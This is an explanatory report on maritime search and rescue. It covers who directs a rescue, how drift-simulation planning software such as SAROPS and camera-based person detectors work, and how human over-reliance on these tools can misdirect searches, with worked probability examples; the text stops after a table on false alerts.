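# Human control of automated systems in maritime search and rescue, and the risks of over-reliance

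## How a sea rescue is run and where automation enters

Maritime search and rescue means finding people in distress at sea, recovering them and bringing them to a place of safety. Coastguards, navies, police forces and volunteer lifeboat crews do this work with satellites that relay distress signals, software that predicts where a drifting person will go, cameras that detect body heat and, more recently, uncrewed aircraft and boats. People still make the decisions, but how far they control the outcome depends on how they work with these tools. An officer who cannot check a calculation may approve it without having any real say in it, and an officer who distrusts a sound calculation may send a lifeboat to the wrong area.

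### Who is in charge

The common reference is the International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue (IAMSAR) Manual. The International Maritime Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization publish it jointly to help states meet their treaty duties on rescue, according to the glossary in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *NATSAR Manual February 2026 Preliminaries* (2026). Australia's national manual is one of many that adapt the international guidance to a single country. Volume II of the IAMSAR Manual covers coordination from shore, and Volume III, most recently the International Maritime Organization's *IAMSAR Manual Vol. III* (2025), covers the ships and aircraft that go to help.

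AMSA's *National Search and Rescue Manual* (2025) divides rescue management into three levels. A search and rescue authority staffs, equips and pays for the system. For each incident, it designates a qualified officer as search mission coordinator to take charge. This coordinator works from a rescue coordination centre, the shore office that receives distress reports and directs search and rescue in its region, and can designate an on-scene coordinator to direct the craft at the site. Interreg NPA's *NAMRO guidelines outline*, which covers mass rescues, calls these levels strategic, operational and tactical. Each ship or aircraft also has its own commander, who answers for its safety and can judge a task too dangerous to attempt.

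### One case, from alert to closure

Suppose the crew of a fishing vessel discover at two in the morning that a deckhand is missing. Nobody has seen him since midnight. The skipper turns back and presses the distress button on the radio, which sends a coded alert, then calls Mayday by voice. If the deckhand carries a personal locator beacon, satellites also relay its signal to a ground station, which calculates the beacon's position, and a control centre passes the alert to the appropriate rescue coordination centre. Volume 2 of AMSA's *National Search and Rescue Manual* (2025) gives distress calls absolute priority over all other transmissions. The rescue coordination centre whose shore station first acknowledges the alert is responsible for the case until another centre takes over.

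By then, someone in the water has been exposed to the cold for up to two hours. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a British public inquiry, describes the effects of such exposure in detail. It examined the night of 23 to 24 November 2021, when more than 30 people died after their inflatable boat swamped in the English Channel. Its survival expert, Professor Michael Tipton, thought that the shock of entering cold water may have drowned some of them at once. He thought most held on to the remains of the boat until the cold disabled their hands, arms and legs, or until they lost consciousness or their hearts stopped, and then drowned. He judged that some were alive until about 07:00 and a smaller number until the early afternoon. Tipton had not seen any French post-mortem findings, but one of the two survivors also remembered about ten people alive in the morning. Those people had something buoyant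 to hold, whereas a deckhand without a lifejacket has to swim while the cold disables their arms and legs.

Each decision during a rescue uses up time that the person overboard may not have. A longer interview with the crew may narrow the search, but the person drifts while they talk. AMSA warns that a late request for help can reduce the chances of survival and greatly enlarge the search area. Rescuers therefore start before the plan is finished. Surf Life Saving NSW's *Search and rescue stages* describes five stages, which are awareness, initial action, planning, operations and conclusion, and allows them to overlap or be skipped. AMSA also divides searches into stages, starting with an immediate response, then covering an area on either side of the expected track, and only then an area that planners calculate.

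Before sending craft, the officers ashore must judge what the alert means, because radios and beacons also produce false alerts. They assign the case to one of three emergency phases: uncertainty, alert or distress. Distress means reasonable certainty that someone faces grave and imminent danger and needs help at once. A man missing from a vessel at night plainly qualifies, but many reports are harder to classify. Until 2026, U.S. Coast Guard policy tied the phase to the form in which the report arrived. *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a service-wide message, ended this practice and replaced the instruction to assume distress with one to evaluate the totality of the circumstances. AMSA's *2025 NATSAR Manual amendment schedule* (2025) similarly calls for the search mission coordinator to consider the whole incident when completing the urgency form.

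More discretion lets an experienced officer spare a crew a pointless sortie, but it also gives the officer's existing beliefs more influence over the decision. In 2021, staff at Britain's HM Coastguard widely believed that callers from small boats exaggerated their distress, and the Cranston Inquiry found that this belief harmed the response. Requiring officers to presume distress gives callers some protection against such beliefs but leads to more wasted launches.

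Next the coordinator decides where to look. Allen, then an oceanographer with the U.S. Coast Guard, described the method in *How does the Coast Guard find people lost at sea?* (2009). Staff interview whoever reported the loss and build scenarios of what may have happened. They choose the search object, here a person in the water, from a list of objects whose drift the service has modelled. A program called SAROPS then combines that choice with wind and current data and simulates more than 10,000 guesses about where the trouble began and where the person might be now. Wind and current data cannot show whether the deckhand wore a lifejacket, or whether the crewmate who saw him at midnight misread the clock. That information comes from people, and the coordinator has to decide how far to believe them.

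The coordinator then picks the craft and briefs them. Under the International Maritime Organization's *IAMSAR Manual* (2019), every craft should receive a detailed search action plan beforehand, stating when, where and how to search. In the Channel case, HM Coastguard did no formal search planning for the helicopter R163 and did not tell its crew that people might be in the water. The crew had to choose their own track spacing, the distance between neighbouring legs of the search, and settled on 0.7 nautical miles. This matched the IAMSAR recommendation for boats of 6 to 10 metres in that night's conditions, but searching for a person in the water requires narrower spacing. The captain told the Cranston Inquiry that knowing about people in the water "does change things". Later drift analysis indicated that the swamped boat was probably in the area R163 covered.

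At the scene, the on-scene coordinator directs the craft and reports to shore, while each crew watches the water with night-vision goggles, infrared cameras and the naked eye. Allen compares the task to looking for a soccer ball in an area the size of Connecticut. AMSA uses the term awareness range for the distance at which an observer can first detect something different from its surroundings but cannot yet recognise it. Inside that range, somebody has to decide whether to leave the search leg and take a closer look, which uses flying time that may be needed to search the rest of the area.

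The commander of the craft that finds the missing person is mainly responsible for the recovery, and chooses the approach and judges the risk to the crew. AMSA tells coordinators to prepare the rescue during the search, so that a craft able to lift the person out is close by when someone sights them.

To close the case, the coordinator must confirm that the person aboard is the person who was missing. In the Channel case, the coordinator at Dover mistook another boat for the one in distress, although the details conflicted, and the search ended with people still alive in the water. If nobody finds the deckhand, the decision to stop searching depends on whether he could still be alive. Surf Life Saving NSW's *Conclusion of SAR operations* allows the authority to stop when further searching has no significant chance of success. A named person makes that judgement with the help of survival models.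 The U.S. Coast Guard lists its mission coordinators separately from the officials who deal with suspending active searches.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

"Automated" can refer to several different parts of this work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine all four at different levels. An infrared camera acquires information, and software that marks a warm spot in the picture as a possible swimmer analyses it. A program that proposes a new search pattern takes part in selecting an action, and an autopilot that flies the pattern implements one.

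The table places the deckhand's case in this scheme.

| Stage | Function that the machine performs | Tool | Decision left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress alert | Gathering information; calculating a beacon's position | Distress radio, satellite beacon | Rescue coordination centre: is the alert genuine, and whose case is it? |
| Assessment | Gathering and storing information | Incident software, location data from phones | Search mission coordinator: which emergency phase applies? |
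| Search planning | Analysing information; proposing where to search | Drift simulation | Search mission coordinator: which scenarios are credible, and which area comes first? |
| Tasking | Gathering information | Vessel tracking, radio, electronic messages | Search mission coordinator: which craft go, and with what briefing? Craft commander: is the task safe? |
| Search | Gathering information; analysing it where detection software is aboard | Infrared camera, night-vision goggles, radar | Crew: is this sighting worth a closer look? On-scene coordinator: who searches where? |
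| Recovery | Carrying out the action, where an uncrewed craft takes part | Mostly crewed lifeboats and helicopters | Craft commander: how to approach and lift the person |
| Closure | Analysing information | Survival model, incident record | Coordinator or authority: is everyone accounted for, and if not, when does the search stop? |

Most of the automation here gathers or analyses information, and people still do nearly all of the deciding and acting. But the automation can also affect what they decide. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same four functions to calculate how much a person contributes to an outcome, and in it the machine's analysis can become an input to the human's. For example, a coordinator may choose between two search areas that a simulation drew. If the simulation was set up for the wrong object, both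 areas may be wrong, and choosing between them will not help the deckhand.

Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it, and can add new demands for coordination. They therefore judged a design first by how it affects human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the harm wrong decisions could do. The scheme is less well supported as a way to predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scheme works well enough for sorting tools, which is how this report uses it.

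### Terms for control and reliance

Most of the tools in the table are decision support, which is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends actions while a person decides. Two other terms apply when a machine can act.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. For example, an uncrewed aircraft that has located a swimmer holds its life raft until an operator authorises the drop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an uncrewed boat steers its own search pattern and an operator ashore can take the helm. The terms apply to individual actions, so an operator can be on the loop for a craft's steering and in the loop for its raft drop.

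*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), a survey of work on autonomous ships, distinguishes remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and steps in only when needed. Under supervision, a backup operator assesses the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits for the system to signal that it needs help and so depends on it to detect its own problems.

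The remaining four terms name ways in which the pairing of person and machine goes wrong.

- Over-reliance is trusting automation more than its performance in the case at hand warrants: a coordinator accepts a computed search area although the wind data behind it are twelve hours old.
- Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own checking, by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag: an observer stops scanning the sea because the detection software is silent, and the aircraft passes a swimmer.
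- Under-reliance is ignoring or overriding automated advice that is correct: after a night of alarms about floating rubbish, an operator dismisses the one that marks a person.
- Skill degradation is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine has taken over the task: a planner who has not plotted drift by hand for years cannot do it when the software fails.

A bad outcome does not by itself prove any of these. A coordinator may follow sound advice and still find nobody, because searchers can cover the right area and miss a person among the waves. To call the decision over-reliance, an investigator has to show that the coordinator trusted the advice more than it deserved in that case.

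### Authority on paper and control in practice

Every row of the table leaves a decision to a person, who is formally in control. To exercise that control effectively, the person also needs enough time to think, the relevant information, the competence to judge it, and some means of changing what happens next. The failures in the Channel in 2021 show how an officer can have full authority and lack all four, even when automation plays little part.

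The search mission coordinator at Dover had the authority to run the case. He worked a twelve-hour shift without a break and told the Cranston Inquiry that he had felt overwhelmed and fatigued. The centre should have had three operational staff for search and rescue, but he was the only fully qualified one, working with two trainees. A more senior officer should have reviewed his decisions, but none did.

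The coordinator also had little information. The surveillance flight had been cancelled because of the weather, the French list of boats at sea arrived late, and staff at first missed a position that people aboard had sent to the centre's mobile phone. The nearest government ship, the French warship *Flamant*, was about 15 minutes from the broadcast position but did not respond to the Mayday relay, the call for all vessels in the area to help. The coordinator did not know that he could ask the French coastguard to send it. The inquiry found that staff on duty had received no training tailored to small-boat rescues.

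He sent only one vessel, the Border Force cutter *Valiant*, which was about 40 minutes away. Lifeboats were available, but he held them back because he expected a busy day ahead. The helicopter used its flying hours on surveillance to replace the cancelled flight, and it was no longer available to search at daylight, when people were still alive in the water.

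## Search planning software and the planner's part in it

In the case of the missing deckhand, the search mission coordinator has to use a few uncertain facts to choose an area for a helicopter to search, drawn as a rectangle on a chart. The probability of containment is the chance that the deckhand is inside that area, and the probability of detection is the chance that the search finds him if he is. Planners multiply the two to get the probability of success. Enlarging the area makes it more likely to contain him but lowers the chance of detecting him, because the crew has to spread the same effort over more water.

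The U.S. Coast Guard's Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS) estimates both probabilities and proposes a search area for each craft. Its results depend heavily on what the planner enters.

### From hand plotting to simulation

*Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) traces the mathematics of search planning to a U.S. Navy research group that began work in 1942 on hunting German submarines in the Atlantic. Bernard Koopman, who joined the group in 1943, worked out how to spread a fixed amount of searching to maximise the chance of finding a stationary object. The Coast Guard applied the theory to rescue in its manual of about 1957. Few people had access to computers, so the manual simplified the theory to let planners do the calculations by hand.

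The hand method could handle only the simplest cases. Some time after 1963, the service began adding modifications that Frost and Stone consider inconsistent with the theory. They call the Min/Max technique the most notorious of these. The planner plotted one position for the least drift and another for the greatest, then searched around both. In about 1970, a program called SARP computerized the modified hand method. The Computer-Assisted Search Planning system (CASP) followed in 1974 and simulated many possible positions instead.

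In 2001 CASP was still the most capable tool available, but its design was more than 25 years old. Frost and Stone complained that the Coast Guard used better techniques to predict the movement of oil spills than to find people, and they recommended a new program that relied on simulation.

Kratzke, Stone and Frost (2010) write in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* that development of SAROPS started in October 2003 and that it became operational in January 2007. However, the boating magazine Soundings reported in March 2009 that 51 operations centres had activated it in January 2006. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Updated Coast Guard SAR Addendum* (2009) announced a policy revision that made SAROPS the primary planning tool, and by 2010 it was the only one the service used for searches at sea.

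The program is now changing again, mainly because of its underlying software. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024) warned that version 2.5 would become unusable because the commercial mapping program it runs on is obsolete. Developers built a web version with a simpler workflow, SAROPS 3.0, which the service opened for training in October 2024. The Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025) reported that version 3.0 was on track to be fully operational between July and September 2025.

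It is unclear whether the changeover kept to that date. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, describes the service's largest overhaul of rescue policy in over three decades and a new qualification for search planners, but does not mention the software. During the transition, staff had to do their required drift exercises in version 3.0, although only version 2.5 was authorised for real cases. A planner could therefore be well practised on one interface but have to use the other in a real search.

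### What the planner enters

Reports of a loss often contradict one another, but the planner can usually group the details into a few consistent stories and enter each one as a scenario. If a deckhand is missing, for example, one scenario might be that he fell overboard after a crewmate saw him at midnight. Another might be that the crewmate misread the clock and last saw him at eleven.

SAROPS has templates for different kinds of scenario. In the simplest, the planner enters a last known position, a time and the uncertainty in each. Another spreads the possible starting points evenly over an area that the planner outlines. The deckhand's vessel was under way, so the planner would use the voyage template and mark the regions the vessel passed through. The simulator generates possible tracks through those regions and picks a random moment on each track for the accident. If the vessel was making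 8 knots, it covered 16 nautical miles in the two hours between the last sighting and the alarm, and he could have gone over the side anywhere along that track. If the crewmate misread the clock and the last sighting was an hour earlier, the distance is 24 nautical miles.

The planner can also mark a hazard, meaning a region and period in which an accident is more likely, and give it an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10. With an intensity of 5, the accident is five times as likely to have happened in any given minute inside the hazard as in a minute outside it. If the skipper reported that the vessel rolled badly while crossing a shoal, for example, the planner would have to decide which intensity fits that description.

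The planner then gives each scenario a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. The simulator creates the same number of particles for every scenario, either 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000, as the planner chooses. Each particle is one possible history of the object, with its own starting point, starting time and path, and the weights determine how much it counts. If the planner gives the midnight story 0.7 and the eleven o'clock story 0.3, the colours on the map will reflect that split, even though the weights are only one officer's opinion of a witness.

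SAROPS lets the planner enter several types of search object at once, each with its own probability, because the planner may not know whether someone reached a life raft. These entries affect both where the simulated particles drift and the software's estimate of how easily a search craft would find them.

### How the particles drift

Once a particle enters the water, currents and wind move it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)*, an information sheet about an earlier version of the software, explains that a server supplies both as values on a grid and that the planner can also sketch them in by hand. For the current, the simulator averages the values at the three nearest grid points, weighting closer points more heavily, and moves the particle at the resulting speed.

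The software then adds a random error, because the data on currents are never exactly right. The error at each time step is correlated with the error at the next, and the correlation halves every hour. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel out over a long drift, leaving the particles bunched too tightly and making the forecast look more certain than it is.

The effect of the wind is harder to calculate. Leeway is the movement of a floating object through the water caused by wind and waves, and researchers measure it by setting objects adrift. Breivik and Allen (2008), in *An Operational Search and Rescue Model for the Norwegian Sea*, describe how such experiments combine satellite positions of the object with measurements of the wind and of the object's motion relative to the current. The researchers then fit a straight line to the results:

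leeway speed downwind = a × wind speed + b

The coefficients a and b differ between a raft, a skiff and a person. The U.S. Coast Guard compiled them for 63 categories of search object. Many objects also veer to the left or right of the wind, and a similar line describes this crosswind movement. Nobody can predict which way a given object will veer, so Breivik and Allen send half of their particles each way. In SAROPS, particles also switch sides at random intervals.

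If the planner selects the wrong type of search object, the software can put the search in the wrong place. Suppose, for illustration, that a raft drifts at 4 per cent of the wind speed and a person in the water at 1 per cent. In a 20-knot wind, the raft moves through the water at 0.8 knots and the person at 0.2. If they started together and the same current carried both, they are 6 nautical miles apart after ten hours. A helicopter crew could search carefully around the raft's forecast position without coming near the person.

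Objects of the same type also differ from each other, so SAROPS gives each particle its own response to the wind. It draws this response at random around the average for that type, and the particle keeps it for the whole drift. The display divides the sea into cells and colours them by probability, from blue for low to red for high.

### From a probability map to search areas

To decide where craft should go, the software also needs to estimate how well each one can search. The basic measure is sweep width, a distance that describes how well a given sensor or lookout detects a given object in given conditions. Frost and Stone explain it using an imaginary perfect detector, which finds everything within a fixed range and nothing beyond it. The sweep width is twice the range at which this detector would find as many objects as the real crew does. A sweep width of half a nautical mile is therefore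 equivalent to perfect detection within a quarter of a nautical mile on each side of the track, although a real crew will miss some objects within that distance and spot others beyond it.

Sweep width changes with the object's size and colour, the sensor and the weather. Measuring it for cameras requires trials of its own, which the next section covers. Once planners have a value, they can calculate how thoroughly a craft can search an area:

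area effectively swept = sweep width × speed × time

coverage = area effectively swept / area searched

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−coverage)

Here exp is the exponential function. The last formula applies to what Koopman called random search. In it, doubling the flying hours doubles the coverage but less than doubles the chance of detection. Frost and Stone say that the formula usually gives a lower bound on that chance for a systematic search that tries to cover the area evenly.

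Another formula, which Koopman derived for visual search in parallel tracks, assumes that the chance of seeing an object at any instant falls with the cube of its distance. At a coverage of 0.9, it gives a detection probability of about 0.74, compared with 0.59 from the random search formula and 0.90 for the imaginary perfect detector. At a coverage of 0.18, all three probabilities lie between 0.16 and 0.18, so the choice of formula matters much more when coverage is high.

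SAROPS uses the random search formula to make a first estimate of where each craft should search. It starts from the cell with the highest probability and adds or removes rows and columns until the probability of success stops improving. It then refines the resulting rectangles with a more detailed calculation, which estimates the chance of detecting each particle from how close the craft would pass to it. Each craft flies or sails equally spaced parallel legs, and rectangles for different aircraft may not overlap. The program counts only 85 per cent of the distance a craft could cover in its time on scene, which leaves time for manoeuvring and investigating sightings.

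The program may not find the best plan, despite the word "optimal" in its name. It tries many combinations of rectangles until time runs out or the user stops it, then reports the best one it has tried. Kratzke and colleagues describe the result as a local maximum, so a different arrangement might do better.

Researchers have also questioned the use of parallel legs. *A^SAR* (2025) presents a path planner that can leave the parallel pattern, and its paths beat parallel legs every time in simulations of the Bay of Fundy, Lake Ontario, the Salish Sea and the Arctic Ocean. But the simulated particles drifted exactly as the planner's own drift model predicted, and a better route is of little help if the probability map is in the wrong place.

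### A worked example with the wrong search object

An invented example shows how much the choice of search object matters. An aircraft searches 100 square nautical miles at 90 knots for two hours, covering 180 nautical miles of track if, for simplicity, all of the flying time counts as searching. The chance that the area contains the object is 0.8. In these conditions the sweep width is 0.5 nautical miles for a small boat and 0.1 for a person in the water.

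| | Small boat | Person in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep width (nautical miles) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Area effectively swept (square nautical miles) | 90 | 18 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Probability of detection | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Probability of success | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Chance that the object is still in the area after the search fails | 0.62 | 0.77 |

If the boat has sunk and its owner is in the water, but the planner has entered a boat, the software shows a success probability of 0.47 when the real figure is 0.13. The aircraft, its track and the weather are the same in both columns, so a coordinator watching the flight on a screen would see nothing wrong. The aircraft would need to fly for ten hours to search for the person as thoroughly as planned. Counting only 85 per cent of the distance, as SAROPS does, would lower the two probabilities to about 0.43 and 0.11 but would not solve the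 problem.

The last row of the table comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

chance still in the area = containment × (1 − detection) / (1 − success)

The numerator is the chance that the object was in the area and the crew missed it. The denominator is the chance that the search would fail for any reason, including that the object was somewhere else. For the boat, this gives 0.8 × 0.41 / 0.53, or about 0.62. An unsuccessful search is therefore evidence that the object is elsewhere, and that evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to detect an object in the area.

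For each particle, SAROPS uses the craft's path to work out the chance that the crew would have missed an object at the particle's position, and multiplies the particle's weight by that chance. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. This shifts weight from particles in well-searched areas to those elsewhere.

After one search, entering a boat as the search object instead of a person in the water lowers the calculated chance that the person is in the original area from 0.77 to 0.62. That might not change the next plan, but the error grows with each search. After three searches of the same area, leaving drift aside, the software gives a chance of about 0.21, when the correct figure for a person in the water is 0.70. Judging by the screen, the planner would have good reason to send the aircraft somewhere else, even though the person is most likely still in the original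 area.

The planner can avoid much of this by including both possibilities in the initial probabilities. If they give the boat and the person a probability of 0.5 each, one failed search raises the probability of the person to about 0.62, because a crew is more likely to miss a person than a boat. The software makes this update by itself, but it cannot do so for a possibility the planner has left out, because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero.

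### The Norwegian model

Norway's system leaves more of the planning to people. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute developed and operates the LEEWAY model, which also moves thousands of simulated objects with forecast winds and currents and can forecast search areas up to 60 hours ahead. As Breivik and Allen described it in 2008, the model estimates the probability of containment but not of detection, and it does not assign craft, so rescuers have to work out how to use the aircraft and boats they have.

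A Norwegian planner has to think about visibility and sweep width, because the software gives no success figure that the planner could accept without question. But the planner must do this reasoning under time pressure and may do it badly. A SAROPS planner gets a success figure in one step and can compare plans, but the figure will look exact even if the sweep width does not suit the search object.

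SAROPS and the Norwegian model would not be good checks on each other. Allen, who helped create SAROPS, also co-wrote the paper on the Norwegian model, and that model uses drift coefficients that the U.S. Coast Guard compiled. If the coefficient for a type of raft is wrong, both systems may misdirect searchers in the same way.

*Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident* (2026) proposes a method computationally light enough for an uncrewed aircraft to update the search area on board while it flies. Of the drift-prediction systems it compares, the paper identifies only SAROPS as designed to fetch weather data in real time.

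### How well the forecasts match real drift

Breivik and Allen compared the Norwegian model's forecasts with the observed drift of life rafts and other objects, and report good agreement in a limited set of field exercises. They also found that the model's search areas grew much more slowly than those of older methods, which they attribute to detailed wind and current forecasts and a better formula for leeway.

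A smaller search area is useful only if it still contains the object. Field exercises are easier than real cases because the experimenters know what they put in the water, where and when. The exercises therefore test the drift calculation but not the planner's guess about where and when a deckhand fell overboard if nobody saw it happen. Kratzke and colleagues explain how SAROPS works but do not compare its maps with where searchers found people.

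A planner also cannot tell from "good agreement" how many miles to allow for error. Frost and Stone illustrate the older hand method with drift errors of 12.5 per cent and 30 per cent of the distance drifted, which are planning assumptions rather than measurements. If a raft drifts 10 nautical miles, these errors come to 1.25 and 3 nautical miles, and a circle with the larger radius has almost six times the area. In the worked example, searching an area four times as large in the same flying hours would reduce the probability of detecting the boat from 0.59 to about 0.20.

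A better test of the forecasts would be to count, over many drifts, how often the object was inside an area that the software had given, say, an 80 per cent chance of containing it. If the object was there only half the time, the stated chance would be too high. Real cases are hard to use for this because the service learns where the object was only if somebody finds it, which is more likely when the forecast was right. A record of successful searches will therefore make the forecasts look better than they are.

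Drifting buoys let a planner check the software's surface current data without first finding the missing person. A crew can drop one at the scene, and its movement shows the surface current there. According to *Advances in Search and Rescue at Sea* (2012), newer buoys that use the Iridium satellite network report much more often than earlier ones. If the buoy moves north while the particles move east, the planner has good reason to doubt the current data. The buoy cannot show how the wind is moving a person, who has a different shape and sits at a different depth in the water.

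The same review concludes that errors in the last known position, the environmental data and the object's drift properties accumulate. It says rescuers often rely on hunches as much as on sophisticated prediction tools. This was an expert judgement from 2012, not a count of decisions, and forecasts may have improved since.

### Which errors the planner can see

The errors differ in how easily a planner can notice them.

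| Source of error | Example | What the planner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | Wrong search object, wrong time, missing scenario | The entries are visible, but nothing shows that one is false or missing |
| Environmental data | Forecast wind too weak; current too small for the grid | Winds and currents can appear on the map, where the planner can compare them with reports from the scene |
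| Model | Leeway coefficients that do not fit the object; detection formula too optimistic | Little or nothing, because the error is part of the calculation |

Input errors are the easiest to correct, but only once someone suspects them. The planner can change the search object and rerun the simulation, and a large change in the map shows that the plan depends on that entry. The Coast Guard's drift exercises include a template for the planner's briefing and a separate guide for the search mission coordinator. A coordinator who hears only the briefing may approve the search rectangles without looking at the weights behind them.

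Errors can also enter after the search. The software needs the track the craft actually followed and the conditions its crew met. If the crew broke off early but the planner records the intended track, the program lowers the weight of particles in water that nobody searched.

The planner can check the environmental data, for example by asking a nearby ship what the wind is. The data can still miss small features. The Norwegian model of 2008 used winds at a resolution of about 20 kilometres and currents at 4 kilometres, so a narrow tidal stream between two islands could be missing from the map. Allen told Soundings that good wind and current data were harder to find for bays, estuaries and harbours than for open water.

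The person using the model cannot see most of its errors. Breivik and Allen, for instance, omit a separate wave calculation because they assume that the measured leeway coefficients already include the effect of waves. SAROPS treats each leg of a search as an independent chance to find the object. This is reasonable if a wave happened to hide a person on the first leg, but too optimistic if a badly adjusted camera would miss him on every leg, and the map would look the same in both cases.

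The coloured area on the screen can also mislead because it reflects only the uncertainties that the planner and the designers put in. The simulator adds random errors to the winds, currents and starting positions, which spreads the area out, so a wide area indicates uncertainty. If the planner enters a precise but false position, the software shows a small, bright patch in the wrong place, which looks more convincing than the wide patch a careful planner would have produced.

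## Finding people in the water with cameras and detection software

Once an aircraft reaches the right search area, its crew still has to spot the deckhand, whose body is mostly under water. According to Sea Technology's *Zelim to Develop AI for USCG SAR*, search crews and drone pilots often scan the surface for hours for an object no larger than a football. Detection software can examine every image without tiring, but it misses some people and can mistake buoys and wave crests for them, so somebody has to check its alerts while the search continues.

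### From an image to a decision

An ordinary camera records light reflected from the sea. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends mostly on their temperature. A detector then processes each image, usually with a neural network trained on images in which annotators drew boxes around the objects of interest. The detector draws boxes on the new image and gives each one a label, such as "person", and a score between 0 and 1.

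A high score means the contents of the box resemble the people in the training images. A score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that 60 per cent of such boxes contain a person, and two detectors can give the same object very different scores. Whoever sets up the system picks a threshold, and only boxes that score above it trigger an alert. With a lower threshold, the system finds more people but raises more false alarms. If the developer fixes the threshold before the flight, the developer partly decides what the operator will look at without having seen the sea conditions that day.

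The operator then checks the alert. ZOE, a program from the Scottish company Zelim, gives visual and audible alerts. In a 2016 demonstration off Cape Cod, the ViDAR system sent a small image to the ground with each detection so the operator could identify the object within seconds, according to a company release quoted in C4ISRNET's *Sentient demonstrates ViDAR for Coast Guard* (2016). If the image is unclear, the pilot may have to turn back for a closer look. Somebody marks the position, drops a raft or sends a lifeboat only after this check.

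The search for the deckhand can fail at any of these steps. The camera may never point at him, the software may score him just below the threshold, the operator may dismiss a correct alert, or the crew may fail to find him again after the aircraft turns.

### What defeats a detector

The most basic problem is how small a person in the water appears from the air. From 120 metres up, a downward-facing camera with a 45-degree field of view covers a strip about 100 metres wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels across, a head 25 centimetres wide spans about five pixels. In a thermal image 640 pixels across, it spans fewer than two. Descending to 60 metres doubles the number of pixels across the head but halves the width of the strip, so the aircraft needs twice as long to cover the area. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) therefore bases the choice of altitude for a thermal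 detector on how it affects the success of the whole mission.

Darkness adds blur because a camera needs a longer exposure to collect enough light. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres during an exposure of a tenth of a second. Without stabilisation, this movement smears the image of a person's head over eight times its width.

Waves hide a swimmer for part of each pass, and their crests and foam can look like a head. Glare can wash out part of an image or create bright spots that resemble an object. Fog scatters visible light and weakens the infrared signal. A thermal camera measures only the outermost surface, so wet hair or clothing close to the temperature of the sea barely stands out. A survival suit makes this worse because it holds in the wearer's heat, which leaves its outer surface cold.

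Detectors also do badly on scenes unlike those in their training images. In *MOBDrone*, Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues (2022) identified the shortage of labelled images as the main difficulty in detecting people at sea from the air, and released more than 125,000 drone images to help fill the gap. But these images come from only 66 video fragments, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they show far fewer different seas, lighting conditions and swimmers than you might expect from their number.

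The thermal detection contest in the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) used images from German, British and Dutch waters. Only vessels and navigational objects were labelled, so a high score is no evidence that a detector can find a swimmer.

### A test on unfamiliar recordings

Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, used the MOBDrone videos to test a possible remedy for blur, the event camera. An event camera records when the brightness at each pixel changes instead of taking complete pictures, which preserves detail during fast movement. Ning and Vandewalle simulated the output of such a camera and trained a detector called RVT-T on it. They compared RVT-T with two conventional detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR-R18, which worked on images with an artificial exposure of a tenth of a second.

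The researchers kept whole recordings out of the training data and used 843 images from five of them for the test. These images contained 835 labelled people in the water or on boats and boards. A detection counted as correct if it scored at least 0.25 and the area shared by its box and the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

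| Detector | Input | People found, out of 835 | False detections | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Blurred images | 185 | 177 | 51% |
| RT-DETR-R18 | Blurred images | 254 | 553 | 31% |
| RVT-T | Simulated events | 311 | 328 | 49% |

The event-based detector found the most people but still missed 63 per cent of those in the water. Blur explains only part of the problem, because the two conventional detectors missed 68 and 62 per cent on the original images. All three systems failed almost completely on one of the five recordings. In another example, moving water triggered so many brightness changes that RVT-T missed a person whom RT-DETR-R18 found.

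In some ways the test was harsher than a real search. One example person was about 8 pixels wide after the researchers shrank the images for the detectors. At that size, a box placed three pixels to one side can count as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the alert would have shown an operator where to look. A crew also needs only one good detection during a pass, not one in every image. The detectors were compact models trained once, from scratch, so a larger or better-trained one might do better.

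The test was much easier than a real search in another respect, because more than half of its images contained a person, whereas almost no images in a real search do. RVT-T produced about 0.4 false detections per image. At that rate, an operator searching open sea at one image a second would receive about 1,400 false detections an hour. Ning and Vandewalle suggest tracking each candidate over time and combining events with ordinary images to separate people from moving water.

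### Why most alerts can be false

Most of a detector's alerts can be false even when its false alarm rate is very low. Suppose a much better detector than those in the test examines one image a second for an hour, and ten of the 3,600 images show a person. Its sensitivity, the share of images showing a person that trigger an alert, is 90 per cent. It raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the images that show nobody. The second column below is for a ten-hour search that also produces only ten images of the person.

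| | One hour | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Images showing a person | 10 | 10 |
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 18 | 180 |
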